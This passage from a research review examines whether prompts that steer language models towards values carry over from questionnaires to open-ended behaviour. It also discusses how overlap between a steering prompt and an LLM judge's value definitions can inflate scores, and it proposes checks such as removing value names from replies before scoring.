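The replies are also fixed in advance, so a model might never write any of them. To check this, the researchers had each model write ten replies to every question, then ranked these and the five Value Portrait replies by probability. The most likely Value Portrait reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15, which is reasonable. For Gemma 3 27B, the median rank was 11, so that model usually gave a higher probability to almost all of its own replies.

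Some of the links between replies and values may be due to chance. Han, Choi and colleagues tested 520 replies against ten values, or 5,200 pairs, and kept the 549 with a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction. About 46 people rated each reply. With so few raters, roughly 4% of unrelated pairs would pass that threshold by chance, or about 220 if all 5,200 were unrelated. Up to 40% of the links could therefore be accidental, which would make any real steering effect harder to detect.

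Still, enough of the links are real that people's questionnaire answers help predict how they react to these replies. Song and colleagues estimated the links from four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, who tended to prefer the replies that matched their own questionnaire scores (p = 0.001).

But people rated the replies, while the models' scores came from how likely they were to write them. In their own experiments, Han, Choi and colleagues asked 44 models to rate how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, as the human participants had done. GPT-4o's left-wing and right-wing personas differed far more in their ratings than left-wing and right-wing people did. This suggests that part of the gap in Song and colleagues' experiment comes from the type of task. A model can show a strong persona effect when it judges a realistic reply, but little sign of the persona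 in the replies it is likely to write.

### Open-ended writing

Judging and writing tasks also gave different results in a comparison of ways to write steering prompts. In *IROTE*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods suffer from "superficial elicitation", meaning that they make a model imitate surface patterns, which is enough for questionnaires but fails on more complex tasks.

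They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o on Schwartz's values, moral foundations and the Big Five. They optimised the prompts on the PVQ-21, PVQ-RR, MFQ and BFI, and held out the Schwartz Value Survey, the MFQ-2 and the BFI-2. The models also answered controversial questions, completed sentences designed to lead them into moral violations, and wrote stories.

The researchers compared their own method, IROTE, with several others. Similarity adds the examples closest in meaning to the question. ICDPO samples several replies and keeps the one whose probability rises most when examples are added to the prompt. PICLe uses a statistical method to choose the examples that best represent a trait. Anthology writes a life story for the persona. EvoPrompt repeatedly changes and combines prompts, keeping the best. The table shows the results for Mistral.

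| Method | Value Survey (higher is better) | Controversial questions (higher is better) | MFQ-2 (higher is better) | Moral violations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.78 | 32.49 | 8.00 | 65.42 |
| Similarity | 5.16 | 21.66 | 7.63 | 70.48 |
| ICDPO | 7.71 | 24.85 | 9.43 | 74.12 |
| PICLe | 8.28 | 54.34 | 7.84 | 60.79 |
| Anthology | 8.50 | 43.57 | 8.81 | 49.90 |
| EvoPrompt | 8.06 | 46.15 | 8.44 | 34.45 |
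| IROTE | 8.36 | 56.60 | 9.23 | 33.80 |

ICDPO is the clearest case of a steering method that worked only on the questionnaire. It had the best MFQ-2 score but the worst score for moral violations, worse than no steering. Anthology came first on the Value Survey but fourth on the controversial questions.

Across the seven rows, the rank correlation between the Value Survey and the controversial questions is 0.75. Between the MFQ-2 and moral violations, counting fewer violations as better, it is only 0.18. How well a questionnaire predicts performance on other tasks therefore depends on the questionnaire and the task, at least in this small model.

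GPT-4o's results are less favourable to the argument. On the controversial questions, its score rose from 33.57 to 93.06 with Anthology, an existing method that prompts the model with a life story, and to 92.70 with IROTE, the new method, so the existing method carried over as well as the new one. But when GPT-4o had to finish sentences about moral violations, Anthology only reduced the score from 65.92 to 62.23, while EvoPrompt reduced it to 45.66 and IROTE to 47.08.

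### Short reflections as a remedy

IROTE replaces examples and life stories with a few first-person statements about what the persona cares about and does. Bai and colleagues choose the text *e* that gives the highest value of:

compactness(*e*) + β × evocativeness(*e*)

Evocativeness is how strongly the model's replies express the target value when *e* is in the prompt. Compactness is how well *e* captures what a set of candidate texts have in common while leaving out details that appear in only some of them. The researchers set β, which controls the balance between the two, to 1.

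The search starts with ten texts written by GPT-4o. In each of five rounds, the model being steered merges the candidates into a shorter text, writes replies with that text in the prompt, and revises the text so that the replies express the value more strongly. The researchers limit the result to about 50 tokens (words or word fragments). For purity, which they call sanctity, one resulting text includes "I cherish ceremonies that bring unity to people" and mentions keeping the environment clean.

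The PICLe prompt for the same foundation lists statements beginning "Whether or not someone", the format of the MFQ's relevance items, whereas the MFQ-2 uses first-person statements. Bai and colleagues blame this difference for the poor MFQ-2 results of example-based methods, and PICLe did leave Qwen's score almost unchanged (8.00 against 7.99 without steering). By the same reasoning, IROTE's good MFQ-2 result may partly come from its first-person statements, which are closer to that questionnaire's format. The sentence-completion task is a fairer test because it shares neither format.

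IROTE works, but its improvement over the best alternative, EvoPrompt, is modest. Averaged over all eight tests and scaled to 100, IROTE scored 80.0 for Qwen, 78.7 for Mistral and 78.2 for GPT-4o, compared with 77.7, 73.7 and 77.2 for EvoPrompt. EvoPrompt's prompts can also be short reflections, so much of the advantage over other methods may come from describing a person's conduct in the first person, and less from IROTE's formula.

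Bai and colleagues still optimised the texts with questionnaires from the same theories as the held-out ones. The PVQ and the Value Survey, for instance, are both based on Schwartz's theory. The open-ended results avoid that problem, but they depend on automated evaluators, which make errors.

### How closely values predict behaviour in people

A defender of steering prompts could reply that values predict behaviour only loosely in people, so a model whose questionnaire answers change more than its behaviour might be realistic. The human data partly support this. Only 549 of the 5,200 pairs in Value Portrait, or 11%, had a correlation stronger than 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variation in people's ratings of a reply.

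Values also explained much less of the variation across these replies than across PVQ items. When Song and colleagues scored each reply by how similar people found it to their own thoughts, η² was 0.084, compared with 0.023 for random labels. The models' average η² on the PVQ-40 was 0.526, compared with 0.231 for random labels. If values explained as much of the variation in a model's reactions to realistic replies as in its PVQ answers, the model would be unlike people.

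Text that seems to express a value may not appeal to people who hold it. Han, Choi and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write replies that each expressed a particular value. Only 11.25% of the replies were linked to the intended value in people's ratings, so the researchers dropped this approach and asked for a range of perspectives.

A rough yardstick follows from the correlations in people. If a value and a behaviour have a correlation of *r*, then people who are *d* standard deviations above average on the value will be, on average:

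*r* × *d* standard deviations above average on the behaviour

Suppose a prompt raises a model's score on a value by two human standard deviations. Given the earlier figures of 0.42 for power and domineering behaviour and 0.12 for hedonism and alcohol use, a power prompt should raise domineering behaviour by about 0.84 standard deviations, and a hedonism prompt should raise drinking by only about 0.24. A model that played every hedonist as a heavy drinker would exaggerate the link between hedonism and drinking.

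The yardstick is approximate. People who differ in their values also differ in age, income and much else, so the human correlation may overstate or understate the effect of changing the value alone. But it provides a target between no effect and perfect consistency, which a behaviour similarity score can't provide because that score ignores the size of the correlations. Yehudai and colleagues could use this yardstick by publishing the size of each correlation in their models next to the human one.

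The weak link between people's values and their replies doesn't fully account for Song and colleagues' persona results. Relative to the spread of the unprompted scores, the personas changed the PVQ-40 profile by 0.67 on average, and the corresponding figure for differences between groups of people was 0.20. If the models' values and replies were connected as they are in people, this exaggerated change in values should have changed the replies at least slightly in the human direction. Instead, the replies changed in nearly the same way for opposite personas.

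## Overlap between the steering prompt and an automated judge

Overlap can also occur when a model writes free text, such as advice, even though there are no questionnaire items for it to match. Researchers usually score the text with an LLM judge, a language model that rates how strongly a text expresses a value. The judge's instructions have to define the value, and they often use the same definition as the steering prompt.

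Suppose the steering prompt is "You greatly value benevolence, which means preserving and enhancing the welfare of people close to you." The model's reply mentions benevolence and other people's welfare. The judge, given the same definition, finds both terms in the reply and gives it a high rating. The prompt's wording has raised the score, even if the advice is the same as the unsteered model's.

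### One reply and three scorers

In this invented example, a user asks the steered model whether to help a brother move house on Saturday or go to a concert. It replies, "Benevolence matters to me, and so does the welfare of the people close to us. Go to the concert, and let your brother pay for movers." It could instead reply, "Give your ticket to a friend and be at your brother's by eight. He'll need someone with a car."

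The table shows how three scorers might rate the two replies. One scorer counts the words "benevolence", "welfare", "caring" and "loyal", and the judges use a scale from 1 to 6.

| Scorer | Reply that names benevolence | Reply that helps the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 2 matches | 0 matches |
| Naive judge | 5 | 4 |
| Strict judge | 1 | 6 |

The word count ranks the replies in the wrong order, and it would do so for any prompt built from the dictionary used to score them. The naive judge gives the first reply credit for its opening sentence, while the strict judge scores only what each reply recommends.

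Some real judges resemble the naive one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) gives its judge a concept and a piece of text, tells it to "point out references to the concept", and asks for a rating from 0 to 2 regardless of logic or fluency. That is reasonable for checking whether a topic appears in a text, but a reply can mention a value without supporting it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tells its judge to go by meaning, because a text can express a concept without using its name. This should help the reply about the car, but the judge could still reward the other reply for the word "benevolence".

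### A judge that must ignore value names

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) told their judge that a concept's name "can never increase the score by itself". They instructed it to rate only the recommendation, actions, trade-offs and reasoning, and usually to give a 1 or 2 to a reply that merely names a value.

The researchers wanted a model's advice to fit the values of the person asking. They collected PVQ-RR answers from 959 Americans and picked 152 people with very different profiles. Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, someone can spend six months documenting street vendors but would have to leave a sister with newborn twins and older neighbours who all rely on their help.

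For each scenario, a classifier rated the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiplied this rating by the person's centred PVQ score and steered towards the two values with the highest products. Their targeted prompt names and defines these two values, along with up to two relevant values that the person cares little about. It also tells the model not to name the values in its reply.

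The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each reply on all 19 values, using a short definition of each, with no information about which two the researchers had targeted. The main result is the rank correlation between a person's value scores and the judge's ratings across the values relevant to the scenario. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Values described in the prompt | Rank correlation |
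|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | none | 0.13 |
| Demographic details | none | 0.13 |
| Full value profile | all 19 | 0.29 |
| Targeted prompt | up to 4 | 0.37 |
| Changed activations | none | 0.34 |
| Extra training for each value | none | 0.38 |
| Changed activations and targeted prompt | up to 4 | 0.48 |
| Extra training and targeted prompt | up to 4 | 0.52 |

The targeted prompt also raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.54 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.06 to 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

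Copying from the prompt can't explain all of this, because extra training worked as well as the targeted prompt and put no value text in the prompt. But the training examples were replies that language models had written to express each value, so the model could have learned a value's typical vocabulary from them.

The targeted prompt and the scoring share a classifier as well as definitions. The classifier chooses both which values the prompt names and which values count towards the correlation, so the score wouldn't show whether other readers disagreed with it about what a scenario involves. Some of the targeted prompt's lead over the full profile may come from this shared classifier.

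Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not report testing the naming rule itself. They could have tested it by giving the judge the same replies with and without value names, once with the rule in its instructions and once without it.

Their example shows why the rule is needed. Despite the instruction not to name values, the model with the full profile recommended the vendor project because of the user's "strong emphasis on achievement, self-direction, and power resources". It also described "face-to-face relationships" as a low priority, apparently a garbled version of the value called face. The model with both extra training and the targeted prompt did not list values this way, but it mentioned the "freedom to direct your own path", which is close to the definition of self-direction. The rule covers names and close variants, but the judge may still count a paraphrased definition as reasoning.

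In this scenario, though, the advice itself changed. The model recommended staying home when given no personalisation or only demographic details, but recommended going with every method based on the user's values.

Results from another judge in the study give reason to doubt that instructions are enough. GPT-4o rated how logical each reply was, and was told not to reward answers for being kind, cautious or conventional. With the targeted prompt, it still gave replies steered towards personal values such as achievement an average of 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for those steered towards social values such as caring. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it was penalising the values rather than the reasoning. If they are right, a judge may also fail to follow the rule about names.

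They also asked 51 people to rate ten replies each. The targeted prompt raised ratings of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale (p = 0.031), while ratings of other values hardly changed. This is good evidence that readers can notice the steering, but the effect is small. Participants saw a value's name and a short definition while rating how much "emphasis" a reply placed on it, so a reply that named the value could have received higher ratings from them too.

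### Shared text in three other studies

In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a 13-billion-parameter model write the next turn of 1,000 everyday dialogues. The baseline prompt asked for a short response. The steering prompt asked for one that "aligns with the value" and named the value. A separate classifier then decided whether the dialogue's last turn and the new response together showed that value. The classifier also takes the value's name as an input, so it shares that word with the steering prompt, and no step removes the word from the responses.

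Their score for a value depends on how many dialogues gained it, kept it, lost it or never had it:

score = gained + kept − lost − 0.5 × never had it

They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. For achievement, the baseline prompt gave 211 + 324 − 87 − 189 = 259, or 0.57 after rescaling. The steering prompt gave 522 + 403 − 8 − 33.5 = 883.5, or 0.93. Averaged over Schwartz's ten values, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The classifier found the requested value in about 55% of cases with the baseline prompt and 82% with the steering prompt.

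The baseline shows how often the classifier detects a value without steering. This is useful because the classifier detects values very easily, finding power in 453 of the 1,000 dialogues before the model had written anything. But the baseline prompt mentions no value, so the rise under steering could come from the model adopting the value, naming it or both. A prompt that told the model to use the word "achievement" without favouring achievement would help separate the two. The rise was also uneven, from 0.39 to 0.85 for self-direction but only from 0.44 to 0.54 for conformity.

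In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used a judge that compares texts instead of rating them. They steered ten models towards 32 values, rights and duties at four strengths, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". Their main prompt extends Rozen and colleagues' Value Anchor. The 500 test questions come from five sources, including opinion surveys and moral dilemmas.

To score a reply, the judge ranks it among five texts from a database, from most supportive of the value to most opposed. It does this three times with different texts, and a statistical model turns the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. The steering prompt describes the value, and language models ranked the database texts against a definition of the same value, so the prompt and the definition share a meaning, though not always the same wording.

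Kim and colleagues also tried prompts that replace the description with three database texts of the desired strength. These texts come from the same pool as the judge's comparison texts. The overlap didn't obviously inflate the results, because the largest shifts were smaller than with the main prompt.

Ranking makes scores more stable, but a judge can still reward a reply for naming the value. The database includes sentences such as "Myles wanted to impress his parents in his baseball game", which expresses achievement without naming it. A judge might easily rank a reply that explicitly mentions devotion to achievement above that sentence.

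Steering also worked about equally well whether or not a question was related to the value. A person who values achievement would have little reason to bring it up when answering an unrelated question, so the models may have been inserting the value wherever they could.

Gemma 3 27B judged all the replies, but it was also one of the ten steered models and among the four that responded most strongly. Kim and colleagues chose it because its rankings were less biased than those of other models, but a judge may favour text like its own. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns about this problem in steering research and notes that the reliability of such judges is still poorly understood.

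One of Kim and colleagues' tests needs no judge to score the answers. They built value profiles of demographic groups from 5% of an opinion survey's data, then asked models to predict each group's most common answers. Compared with prompts that only named the group, the profiles raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. The profiles came from the same survey and the gains are modest, but a judge that rewards value names couldn't have produced those gains.

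Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, went furthest in separating the prompt's wording from the test. They studied models that choose between replies on a user's behalf, including the reward models that developers use in training. For each of 24 statements from the World Values Survey, GPT-4o wrote two replies to a related user question, one supporting the statement and one leaning the other way. The researchers told GPT-4o never to mention the survey or the statement. The tested model then saw a user profile and had to pick the reply that the user would prefer. The correct answer depends on the stance GPT-4o was told to take in each reply, so no judge scores the result.

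The profile and the replies still overlap in meaning. If a stance was hard to work into a reply, GPT-4o's instructions suggested an example such as "For someone who values family above all else". This doesn't quote the survey, but it nearly restates a profile line about the importance of family.

Without a profile, the tested models chose correctly in about 42% of cases. With the full profile of about 200 statements, the best model reached about 75%, and with only the relevant statements, more than 99%. The last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations where GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly with that information. Still, the gap shows that the task is much easier when the prompt contains only the statement behind the test.

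Their results also suggest that style can mislead a judge. When one reply matched the user's values and the other the user's preferred style, the models favoured the reply in the preferred style by about 33 percentage points. A steering prompt that changes a model's tone could therefore change a judge's rating without changing the values in the reply.

### How well judges agree with people

Agreement figures vary with the task people were given. In Kim and colleagues' study, 25 people compared pairs of texts and agreed with the database's ranking 85.3% of the time. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.48 with individual people's ratings of the same replies. The correlation was slightly higher for steered replies (0.51) than for unsteered ones (0.44), so steering didn't reduce the judge's agreement with readers.

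A correlation of 0.48 is respectable for this task. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite research in which even trained annotators agreed only moderately about the values in a text. They also cite studies, some by Jahanbakhsh, in which language models matched the consensus better than individual annotators did.

High agreement between a judge and a human can also come from shared instructions. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge's labels matched a human's 94% of the time, but the only human labeler followed the judge's protocol and label definitions. The agreement shows that the judge applied the rules correctly, but it can't show whether the rules reward the right thing.

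Kim and colleagues also compared their method with ValueNet's human-annotated labels. Ranking put pairs of texts in the same order as the labels 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.4% for direct ratings. Abbo and Belpaeme trained their classifier on ValueNet, and it scored an F1 of 0.66 on the test set.

But labels like these may not show what people with a given value would say. Value Portrait, by Han and colleagues, found that people's PVQ scores supported only 5% of a sample of ValueNet labels and two of 20 labels in another dataset, FULCRA. ValueNet counts "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" towards universalism, but people who said they would do this tended to score lower on universalism.

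The replies in Value Portrait can also correlate with values in ways few readers would guess from the text. One advises a lonely person to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. People who identified with it tended to score higher on achievement (a correlation of 0.49) and lower on benevolence (−0.34).

Some of these correlations are probably due to chance, and Han and colleagues measure who agrees with a text, whereas most judges estimate which value it expresses. The value a text expresses may be enough for advice that should reflect a user's values, but who agrees with the text matters more when simulating people who hold a value. Agreement between judges and human annotators doesn't establish who agrees with a text, because both may share the same stereotype.

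The two approaches can also disagree about whether steering worked. When Han and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards benevolence, its Value Portrait score rose by only 0.11 for benevolence but by 1.08 for security. They conclude that the model lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But GPT-4o might have favoured replies that sound benevolent, which aren't always the replies benevolent people identify with. A judge reading its free text could have judged the steering successful.

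### Checks on a judge's score

The simplest check is to score every reply twice, once as written and once without the value's name and the phrases from its definition. If the steering effect is smaller for the edited replies, the difference came from the removed words. Deleting words can leave an obvious gap, so it may be better to have a model that hasn't seen the steering prompt summarise what each reply recommends and why. The edited score may be slightly too low, because people who hold a value sometimes name it.

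Researchers could test the judge directly by replacing "benevolence" with "achievement" in the reply about the concert and leaving the advice unchanged. If the achievement rating rises, the judge is responding to the label. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge would be a good candidate for this test because its instructions forbid it from doing so.

Researchers can also give the judge a different definition from the one in the prompt. For benevolence, they could ask whether the advice helps someone close to the user but leaves the user somewhat worse off. This won't make the judge fully independent, since its training data probably included Schwartz's theory and it may recognise benevolence in any wording. Using a judge from a different model family reduces the risk that it favours its own style, but its training data probably included the theory too.

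Human raters are the strongest check if they haven't seen the prompt or its definitions and don't know which replies came from the steered model. They could describe in their own words what the adviser seems to care about, and other people could match those descriptions to values. Each reply needs several raters, just as a questionnaire needs several items. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.68, and the average of ten has 0.81.
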